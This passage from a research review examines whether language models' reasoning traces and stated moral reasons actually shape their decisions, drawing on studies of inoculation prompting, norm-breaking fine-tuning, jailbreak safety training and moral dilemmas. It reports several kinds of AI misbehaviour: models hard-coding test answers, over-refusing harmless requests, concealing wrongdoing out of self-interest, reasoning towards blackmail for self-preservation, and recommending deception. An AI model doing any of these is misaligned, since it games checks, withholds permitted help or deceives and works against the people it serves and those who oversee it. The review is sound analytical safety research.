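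But the model has still learned to hard-code. When Africa and Holmes tested it with the inoculation prompt or close variants, it hard-coded answers to 75.6% of problems, compared with 31.5% for the original model. *Conditional misalignment* found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt can bring back inoculated misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. This is evidence against the idea that the model has learned a sensible rule about when the behaviour is allowed. It seems to have tied the behaviour partly to the prompt's form.

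### Fairness norms with selfish reasons

In the perfect-labels experiment, the solutions were good but some of the thinking was bad. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad reasons and bad actions together. They used Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday situations drawn from Reddit communities, each with a short rule of thumb and an action. They selected situations about fairness and cheating where more than 75% of annotators agreed on the rule.

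GPT-5 mini expanded each situation into a scenario of about 250 words. For the norm-breaking version of the data, it also replaced the rule and the action with their opposites. Its instructions were to take a cynical view in which other people are hostile and judgemental, and to justify the behaviour as self-protection or reputation management. In the tenant's case, the rule that you shouldn't sign for someone who hasn't agreed might become a rule to keep the arrangement quiet because people will assume the worst.

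The training data therefore contained reasons, though not in reasoning traces or a separate rationale field. The rule of thumb is a short value rationale, and in the norm-breaking data it often included a selfish motive. Hedging verbs such as "protect", "minimize" and "avoid" appeared in 81.5% of the norm-breaking examples and 0.8% of the norm-following ones. So when the norm-breaking models gave selfish reasons, they were partly reproducing their training text.

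The team fine-tuned three models on each version of 2,894 examples, then asked them to write a rule and an action for 1,819 new scenarios. GPT-5 mini judged whether each response agreed with the original norm and whether the action followed from the rule. The table combines the published categories.

| Model | Training | Agrees with the original norm | Action doesn't fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
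| LLaMA-3.2-11B | None | 91.5% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | Norm-following | 83.1% | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | Norm-breaking | 36.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | None | 95.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Norm-following | 82.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Norm-breaking | 49.7% | 12.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | None | 53.8% | 15.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | Norm-following | 65.8% | 45.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | Norm-breaking | 33.3% | 14.1% |

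Norm-breaking training moved all three models away from the norm. Surprisingly, norm-following training made two of the models agree with the norm less often, and made all three much more likely to state a rule and then describe an action that didn't fit it. This training may have weakened the connection between the models' reasons and actions. However, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, often disagreed with the first about whether an action fitted its rule. The two judges' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

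### From safety rules to self-interest

The team also posed 100 dilemmas in which the model itself had to act. In half of them, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the others, an administrator's system finds that favouritism decided an appointment. The model chose whether to conceal or reveal the information and gave a rationale.

Two of the researchers, who didn't know which model had written each rationale, sorted a sample into four groups: safety compliance (citing rules or professional limits), normative enforcement (citing principles such as truth or fairness), instrumental self-interest (citing goals such as protecting a reputation), and incoherent answers. Their agreement was good, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.84. The sample had 180 rationales per model, 20 for each of nine combinations of training and prompt.

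Before fine-tuning, 40% of LLaMA's rationales concerned safety compliance and 40% concerned normative enforcement. After norm-breaking training, 85% were self-interested. Pixtral's share of self-interested rationales also rose, to about 65%, but about 55% of its rationales had been incoherent before fine-tuning. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its rationales still cited moral principles after the training.

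In one published example, an auditor asks about an account that executives had protected from a money-laundering investigation. The original LLaMA reveals the executives' intervention for the sake of transparency. The norm-breaking version says the investigation found nothing, citing confidentiality and the risk to the company's reputation. The training scenarios were Reddit-style personal stories, so the self-protective norm carried over to a new role even though the prompt didn't mention the norm.

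But "self-interest" is a loose label for that rationale, which protects the company but also appeals to the professional rule of confidentiality. The study is also unclear about which action is harmful in these dilemmas, because concealing information counts as the safe choice in its design but as misaligned in its discussion of the results. The change in reasons is therefore easier to interpret than the change in actions.

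The direction of influence is also uncertain. The required format puts the choice before the rationale, so the written rationale can't have influenced the choice. Training changed both, and the rationale may fit the action the model has already picked. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues accept that the rationales may be post-hoc, but argue that an auditor can still use them to trace a model's priorities back to its training data, much as an institution has to answer for the explanations it gives.

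It is harder to attribute the shift to the norms in particular. The norm-breaking rules and actions were more than twice as long as the others, used a much larger vocabulary, and came from a single model, so style could account for some of the shift. A better comparison would pair the same actions with different reasons. One model could learn to decline to forge the tenant's signature out of respect for the manager, and another to decline because someone might trace the forgery. Both would train on good decisions, as in the perfect-labels experiment. Testing them on a new case with no risk of discovery would show whether the selfish reason had affected the second model's behavior.

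### System prompts that override the training

The team repeated the dilemmas with two other system prompts. One told the model that truth is the highest good and that it must choose truth over secrecy. The other told it to protect its user and its own continued operation, and to lie if necessary.

Under the honesty prompt, every sampled rationale from all three versions of LLaMA, including the norm-breaking one, cited moral principles. Under the loyalty prompt, 85% of the original LLaMA's rationales were self-interested, the same share that norm-breaking training had produced without a prompt. Only 15% of the norm-following version's rationales still cited safety rules, so norm-following training gave little protection.

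These prompts specify both the choice and the reason for it, so a model's compliance is weak evidence of what it has internalised. They also leave the weights unchanged. The norm-breaking LLaMA gave selfish reasons in 17 of 20 rationales without the honesty prompt and in none of 20 with it, so an auditor who tested it only with that prompt would have missed the self-interest.

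## Does safety reasoning change the decision?

In the fairness experiment by Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, the reasons came after the choice, whereas a reasoning trace comes before it. Deliberative alignment relies on that trace to influence what the model decides.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested whether traces have that influence in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a Princeton study from June 2026. They used four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* The test set had 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless requests of kinds that models tend to refuse. Four safety classifiers judged whether each answer refused or complied.

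### What a probe can read at the first token

Linear probes are the simple classifiers that Cox and colleagues trained on models' internal activations. The version that Ri and colleagues used multiplies every number in a token's vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ does the conversion. A probe this simple can't compute much, so if it predicts refusals well, the model must already represent something closely related to refusal.

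Ri and colleagues took the vector at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen case of compliance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was about 88%. The text of the first token predicted almost nothing, as one would expect when so many traces open with a word like "Okay". The probe therefore relied on information in the internal state, which the model had computed from the prompt.

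The published refusal rates suggest that the probe detected more than whether a request was truly harmful. The models complied with many harmful requests and refused many harmless ones, so a probe that detected only true harmfulness would predict refusals with a balanced accuracy of roughly 55 to 65%, depending on the model.

It could still have been detecting how dangerous the model judged a request to be, rather than a decision to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) separates the two by putting a medical model's internal states into words. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, signs of the same concerns appeared but the model complied.

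### How soon the outcome stops varying

A more direct test is to stop a trace partway and let the model finish it several times. Ri and colleagues sampled eight answers from each partial trace. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, continuation variance is the mean, over all partial traces, of

4q(1 − q)

If all eight answers are refusals, q is 1 and the value is 0. If seven are refusals, q is 0.875 and the value is about 0.44. If four are refusals, q is 0.5 and the value is at its maximum of 1.

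A model that decided by tossing a fair coin would average less than 1, because eight tosses often don't split evenly. The variance of the share of heads in eight tosses is 1/32, so the expected value is

4 × (1/4 − 1/32) = 0.875

This is the reference for a completely undecided model. After the first fifth of the trace, continuation variance was already below 0.2.

A mean of 0.2 could arise if each partial trace led to one outcome about 94% of the time. It could also arise if 77% of partial traces had a fixed outcome and the other 23% were equally likely to end either way. In the second case, the rest of the trace would matter a good deal for a minority of requests. The model can also do some real reasoning in the first fifth of a trace. In a 1,000-word trace, that is 200 words, which is enough to restate the request, recall a rule and reach a view.

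### Switching the reasoning off

Ri and colleagues also compared each model's usual decision on a prompt with its decision when thinking was switched off. The two decisions had the same label for 70 to 97% of prompts.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Qwen3-8B complied with about 91% of all prompts, harmful and harmless together, and two unrelated sets of decisions with that compliance rate would agree on about 83% of prompts. So the comparison shows that most decisions don't need the trace, but the trace could still matter for the less obvious ones.

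When reasoning changed decisions, it didn't improve them overall. Three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests as they reasoned longer. GPT-OSS-20B became safer with more reasoning but also refused more harmless requests. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point had little effect. Jiang and colleagues saw reasoning reduce safety more sharply in R1-7B, which was much safer with an empty trace than with its own reasoning.

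Other comparisons disagree about whether reasoning helps. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) concludes that it does, because reflection can move a model from an unsafe state to a neutral one and then to a safe one. *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) points out that a comparison of 32 models by Li and colleagues, which found reasoning models generally safer, used attack success rates, which don't penalise over-refusal. The same objection applies to much of the favourable evidence. The paper's summary page reports tests of 18 models from five families, each with reasoning and ordinary versions. Reasoning did not improve refusal accuracy in four of the five families. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, and a distillation experiment indicated that its advantage came from reinforcement learning and that imitating reasoning traces did not reproduce it.

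### Apparent changes of mind

Many traces look like deliberation. A model handling the tenant's request might write that the tenant badly needs the reference and that a signature would do little harm, then note that the manager hasn't consented. To test whether such shifts affect the decision, Ri and colleagues had three language models label every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards compliance, leaning towards refusal, or neutral. They then generated 100 final responses from the text before and after each apparent change of mind, and tested whether the refusal rate differed significantly.

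| Model | Apparent changes of mind per trace | Changes that significantly shifted the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Only 15 to 34% of traces contained an apparent change of mind, and 71 to 92% of those changes had no significant effect. About 74% of the changes came when the model's decision was already almost certain to stand.

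When a passage did shift the outcome significantly, the shift was in the direction of the passage's argument 87 to 98% of the time. Although the models seldom deliberate about safety in writing, they evidently can, which is encouraging.

These counts are approximate because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, although they rarely gave three different labels. With 100 responses at each point, the significance test would also usually miss modest effects, such as a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%.

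### What safety training did to the traces

Ri and colleagues then trained the same four models with six methods intended to improve safety:

- **STAR-1** uses 1,000 traces that apply a safety policy.
- **SafeKey** builds on STAR-1 and gives extra training on the sentence where a trace turns towards a safe answer.
- **R1-ACT** uses 959 harmful requests, with short traces that identify the harm and declare further thought unnecessary.
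- **ThinkSafe** uses traces from the model itself, which it writes for harmful requests under an instruction to refuse.
- **RAPO** fine-tunes on safety reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk.
- **STAIR** fine-tunes on structured safety reasoning, then searches among possible traces for better and worse examples and trains on the pairs.

The table gives the results for three of the models. AS is the attack success rate and OR is the over-refusal rate, so lower is better in every column.

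| Training | Qwen3-8B: AS | Qwen3-8B: OR | Phi-4: AS | Phi-4: OR | GPT-OSS: AS | GPT-OSS: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 52.7% | 33.5% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
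| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 55.4% | 53.4% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Every method raised Olmo's over-refusal rate, from 21.2% to between 27.7% and 49.9%. RAPO cut Olmo's attack success rate from 70.6% to 17.7%, while R1-ACT raised it.

No method improved both measures on any model, and Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods generally move models along a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But some models also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. We can measure this by averaging the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. A model that refuses at random scores 50%, however often it refuses. RAPO raised Qwen3-8B from 54% to 65% and Olmo from 54% to 66%, but it lowered Phi-4 from 57% to 46% and GPT-OSS from 64% to 44%. Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO to the trace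 formats of Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, which may have contributed to their lower scores.

The GPT-OSS results also show that earlier training can be fragile. Training GPT-OSS on a thousand STAR-1 traces raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%, although STAR-1 also teaches a model to reason from a safety policy.

The effects on deliberation depended partly on who wrote the traces. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, a probe could predict the outcome at the first token about as well as before. Both methods reduced apparent changes of mind, including those that affected the outcome. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from other sources, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11. They also reduced the total number of apparent changes, but largely preserved those that affected the outcome. Ri and colleagues excluded R1-ACT from this comparison because it failed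 as a defence.

Adding safety reminders to a trace while the model writes it didn't produce more deliberation either, though it did change the model's decisions. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that such phrases are pivotal to safe answers, and built SafeRemind, a method that inserts them. In the Princeton tests, SafeRemind cut the success rate of attacks on Olmo from 70.6% to 32.5%, but raised its over-refusal rate from 21.2% to 44.9%. Apparent changes of mind in Olmo's traces fell by more than 60%, as did those that shifted the outcome.

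The training data may explain why the trained models deliberated so little. *ThinkSafe* (2026) is based on the idea that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm. To elicit this ability, the method tells the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model is therefore given the verdict before it writes the trace, much as the teachers were in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment. R1-ACT's traces train the model to stop deliberating. A student trained on either kind of trace has little chance to learn how to start undecided and reach a decision.

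Training on reasons can improve decisions even when the model doesn't deliberate before answering. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on refusal statements, on rationales, and on both. Models trained on rationales alone complied with many more harmless requests that looked harmful, but still rarely complied with harmful ones. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not give the other models the same advantage, so the gain seems to have come from the training text rather than from reasoning before the answer.

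### Rewarding unsafe thoughts

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reached a similar diagnosis using a different method. They scored the harmfulness of traces and answers for 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. In the four models they tested, most traces contained no harmful line of thought. When a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to as well. They describe safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already settled on.

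Their remedy rewards the trace and the answer for opposite things. Let m be a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, z the trace and y the answer. For a harmful prompt, the rewards are

r(z) = min(m(z), 0.3)

r(y) = 1 − m(y)

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to write more and more harmful traces. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness. When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the traces became increasingly harmful anyway, even on harmless prompts. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text made training stable.

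The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and avoiding over-refusal among open models of its size, and performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method. It also resisted attacks that insert harmful text into the trace.

In the published example, the model works through a plan for blackmail and then abruptly refuses because the activity is illegal. It has learned to give a safe answer despite the preceding argument. This behavior protects the model from attackers who tamper with its reasoning, but it is a poor template for value rationales, where the answer should follow from the argument.

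### A predictable answer can still depend on the trace

A model's internal state before the trace is the same every time it gets the same prompt, so if it refuses in some attempts and complies in others, the difference must come from the tokens it sampled. Yamaguchi and colleagues used this to measure how much traces affect compliance. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace, then compared the variation in compliance across all 25 answers to a prompt with the variation among answers from the same trace.

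Holding the trace fixed sharply reduced the variation in all four models, which included Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some prompts produced refusals whatever the trace, in line with the Princeton results, but for others the choice of trace determined the outcome.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined when the outcome became fixed for prompts of the second kind. This happened gradually over the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, but often in the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For a request about identity theft, traces that opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit the crime led to a compliance score of 0.98. Traces that opened with the observation that someone was asking how to commit it led to a score of 0.00. The same openings had similar effects on another model distilled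 from DeepSeek-R1.

This is clear evidence that traces can influence decisions, but it doesn't show that the influence comes from weighing reasons. The two opening sentences differ in whether they treat the request as the model's own problem or as something a stranger has asked, and neither contains a reason to refuse.

The probing experiments by Cox and colleagues also show that a model's answer can be predictable before the trace and still change. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, probes applied before the trace predicted the answer almost perfectly, yet replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of the answers in every model. The probes did worst on logic problems, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.88, where writing a trace also generally helped most.

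A decision may also be predictable because the model reliably finds the right reason. Suppose the tenant's model almost always mentions the manager's missing consent, and refuses because of it. If an experimenter deletes that sentence and lets the model continue, the model will probably raise consent again a few lines later. The refusal rate will then hardly change, and the test will show no effect. The Princeton sentence test can't rule this out, because it doesn't prevent the model from raising the same idea again.

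Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied the blackmail scenario with four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. They generated 100 continuations from each sentence of traces that led to blackmail. Their basic measure gave every type of sentence about the same importance. They then designed a measure that counts only continuations in which the sentence's idea never came back. On this measure, sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the employee about the affair, stood out as important.

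Removing statements about self-preservation still had almost no effect on the outcome. When the models wrote that their survival came before ethics, one to four attempts were usually enough to remove the idea for good. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly post-hoc rationalisations. So the trace helped produce the decision, but the reason it gave did not. A value rationale could also fail to influence the decision it explains.

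### Harder questions and larger models

The Princeton models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, although some of the internal measurements gave similar results for Qwen3-32B. Larger models don't necessarily deliberate more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict multiple-choice answers at every point in a trace. Across the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict a larger model's answer more accurately from the start. A larger model may know more answers without having to work them out.

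Question difficulty also mattered. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose during a trace for their probes and for another language model that read the text to identify the answer. A gap near 0 means that the two rose together, so the text reflected the model's internal progress as it happened. For the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the model's expected answer, though not consistently at the same step.

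A request for help with identity theft is like the easy questions because a model can recognise it at once, while a moral dilemma may be more like the hard ones. But some moral questions are easy. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted judgements about everyday social behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, and writing a trace hardly changed the models' accuracy.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) tested choices with more at stake on both sides. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When models including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash answered immediately, they recommended honesty over deception about 80% of the time. Reasoning before answering made them recommend honesty more often, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

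Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments themselves caused the change. They had Gemini 3 Flash read traces from Gemma 3 27B, cut off before the decision, and predict what the model would recommend. Its predictions were correct for 97% of the traces that led to honesty and 53% of those that led to deception. They describe the second figure as no better than chance, but a model that ignored the traces and guessed "honest" 97% of the time would have been correct for only 3% of the deceptive ones. The traces were therefore quite informative, and in a balanced sample, a prediction of deception would have been correct about 95% of the time. Still, many deceptive recommendations followed traces that gave no hint of them, often because the trace read like an even-handed list of pros and cons.

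Their alternative explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question, sampling a new trace or adding noise to the model's activations turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Writing any trace might then push the model back towards honesty, regardless of its content. Part of this pattern may simply reflect how often the model recommends honesty. If it usually does, a deceptive answer is more likely to be a chance result, and a second attempt will tend to reverse it.

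Macar and colleagues tested the effect of moral content more directly by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into traces about blackmail. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces had little effect on the final decision, but sentences the model had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A trace can therefore look irrelevant to a decision because the experimenter's edit was unlike what the model would write. Training on value rationales might avoid this problem by leading the model to write about ethical considerations on its own. Repeating the test before and after such training would show whether these new sentences affect the decision as much as the model's earlier ones did.

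## Do stated moral reasons match moral judgements?

A model has more to weigh and explain in a moral dilemma than in most harmful requests, so its explanation has more room to differ from its choice.

### Mature explanations, ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for gaps between stated moral reasons and moral judgements in 13 models, including Ministral 8B, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six classic dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. The others involve a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor who could withhold the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The models answered under three prompts, which asked for a direct response, step-by-step reasoning, or the view of a moral philosopher.

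Other language models then graded the explanations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those in the middle from social expectations and rules, and those at the top from abstract principles. The graders put 86% of responses at Stages 5 and 6, and even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17. Only 10% of responses were at Stage 4, compared with about half of people.

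Models' explanations and choices were strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, chiefly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often paired high-stage explanations with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. They call this moral decoupling but give no overall rate for it.

The paper concludes that alignment training probably teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance. The evidence that models use this language is good, but the evidence that they lack the substance is weak. The paper's appendix sorts choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treats rule-breaking as what principled reasoning should lead to. In Kohlberg's theory, though, the stage depends on the argument, not on the choice it supports. A model that told Heinz not to steal because the pharmacist has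 rights could count as decoupled, meaning that its reasoning and choice don't match, even though its reason supports its choice.

Kasat and colleagues also found that each model's Kohlberg stage barely changed between dilemmas, and inferred that the models weren't responding to the problem. But two very different arguments can both be Stage 5, and the models' choices did vary. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas and nearly always followed it in the doctor's dilemma. The researchers also acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training rewards. A high stage is therefore only weak evidence that a model reasons well, and it doesn't show that the model's stated reasons are empty rhetoric.

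### Reasons given before and after a decision

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* tests whether models give different reasons when they decide before giving them. In its 640 trolley problems, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups to save. The groups contain one to five people and differ in age, gender, social status or fitness.

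A judge model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving the person with the most to contribute. The other eight are deontological, meaning they appeal to duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The table gives averages across all the models.

| Order | Consequentialist share minus deontological share | Score for saving the larger group |
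|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decision, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the reasons given before the decision and 62% of those given after it. The paper's abstract describes the earlier reasons as favouring duties, but on average they were almost evenly split between duties and consequences.

Surprisingly, models that decided before reasoning referred more to outcomes but chose to save fewer people. The researchers suggest that these models relied on learned associations with groups such as doctors or criminals, then justified the result by its consequences, which would be post-hoc rationalisation.

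The difference in reasons doesn't establish this, because the order changed the choices too. If a model saves one doctor when it answers immediately and five criminals when it reasons first, it should give different reasons. A better comparison would use only the problems where a model made the same choice in both orders. Even then, a model that gave different reasons might have reached the same choice through different reasoning each time and described it correctly.

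Order also affects more ordinary judgements. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in personal disputes from Reddit. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed only 8.3%.

In the trolley study, reasons given before a decision also predicted how often a model saved the larger group better than reasons given afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but accept that they can't establish causality. The correlation is across models, not individual decisions. Models that often mention the number of lives tend to save more people, which could be true even if mentioning it never changed a decision.

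Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with thinking switched on and off. Across 100 scenarios, thinking changed 1 to 9% of each model's verdicts and 9 to 19% of the labels the model gave to its own ethical approach. The larger change in labels may not mean that thinking affects the justification more than the decision, because there were six labels and only two verdicts. Labels also varied more over three runs with identical settings, in 4 to 22 scenarios per model compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts, so much of the difference could be noise.

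### Switching between moral theories

A model can also switch from one kind of moral reason to another partway through a trace. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the text drew on each.

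In traces from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time. It stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18% of traces.

Switching between moral theories isn't necessarily a fault. A good trace about the tenant's letter might consider the manager's consent, then the harm to the landlord, then what an honest person would do. The leading theory also averaged only 36 of 100 points, so a small difference in scoring could register as a switch. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, step-by-step reasoning was 60.8% accurate when models could use any theory and 53.4% when they had to keep to one.

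Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mix of theories in each step from the model's internal state. The best probes used layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen. Compared with always predicting the usual mix for that step, they reduced error by 22% in Llama and 17% in Qwen.

Unlike the first-token probes that predict refusals, these probes read the model's state after it has finished writing a step, so they may be detecting the words it has just used. Their success doesn't show that a theory guided those words, let alone the verdict.

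Intervening on the model's internal state is a more direct test. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between traces that kept to one theory and traces that switched, then added it to the model's activations as it reasoned. The table shows how accuracy changed at the highest intervention strength reported for each model.

| Model | Traces that kept to one theory | Traces that switched |
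|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3% → 64.7% | 61.0% → 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6% → 62.2% | 51.8% → 58.3% |

Some judgements probably changed, but the reason may be compression rather than the intervention. Huang and colleagues ran the altered models in a compressed 4-bit format and the unaltered ones without compression.

The researchers focus on the accuracy gap between the two kinds of trace, which grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen and fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. With 500 traces per model, each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so these shifts are too small to interpret. The researchers say the effect isn't evidence of better reasoning.

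Finding the part of a model responsible for moral judgement is difficult. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on neurons that researchers had selected as moral affected moral judgements more than other normative judgements in only 4 of 14 models.

### Scoring the reasoning by rubric

*MoReBench* grades a model's reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios in which either a person wants advice or an AI must act. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in total, wrote 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 per scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks whether the reasoning trace meets each criterion.

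A trace satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative criterion by avoiding it. As the paper describes it in words, the score is

(total weight of satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria)

with minus signs ignored. A short rubric for the tenant's request might give 3 points for noting that the manager hasn't consented, 2 for considering the landlord's reliance on the letter, 2 for proposing an honest alternative, and −3 for suggesting how to imitate the manager's style. A trace that covers consent and reliance, proposes nothing, and avoids the bad suggestion scores (3 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 0.8.

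The rubrics can expose weaknesses in what models write. On average, traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another.

However, a high score can't establish that a model used the reasoning. To check that the rubrics were fair, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55. Similar scores are what a benchmark for contested questions needs, but they also mean that swapping the answers that follow two such traces wouldn't change either trace's score. As with An and Du's keyword reward, training a model to satisfy the rubric might improve its prose without changing its decisions.

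A low score is also hard to interpret. In three of the model families, the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because larger models do more of the reasoning internally and write less of it down. For closed models such as GPT-5, the graded text is usually a summary of the trace.

### When no answer is wrong

In arithmetic, an error can reveal that a trace is unfaithful. If the trace gives 7 × 8 as 54 and the model then answers 56, the answer didn't come from the trace. Outside influences also show up as errors, as when Bao and colleagues put a wrong suggestion in an addition prompt.

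A dilemma provides no such signal. Suppose a model advises one user to report a colleague and another to keep quiet, and the real cause of the difference is the colleague's nationality. It can cite fairness for the first answer and loyalty for the second. Both answers and both reasons are respectable, so a reader who sees only one conversation has nothing to object to.

Using benchmark labels in place of right answers only partly solves this. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when pushed towards the right one, and a right answer 31.8% of the time when pushed towards the wrong one. On moral questions, these rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised both rates.

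Kim and Flanigan conclude that models have no stable moral reference point to check such pressure against. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is chance level for a two-option question. If the labels are unrelated to a model's own views, a push towards the label is no different from a push away from it, so the two rates should be about equal. The result could reflect a problem with the labels or the question format.

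### Changing one fact

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons and verdicts change together, even if they don't know the right verdict. They change one fact in a dilemma, run the model again, and compare the new reasons and verdict with the originals.

Measuring how edits to a dispute affect a model's verdict requires a baseline for random variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits, such as changing the weather, to 2,939 disputes, and 7.5% of verdicts changed. Verdicts changed at least as often when the models judged the same text again, so this result doesn't show sensitivity to irrelevant details. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, clearly more than the baseline.

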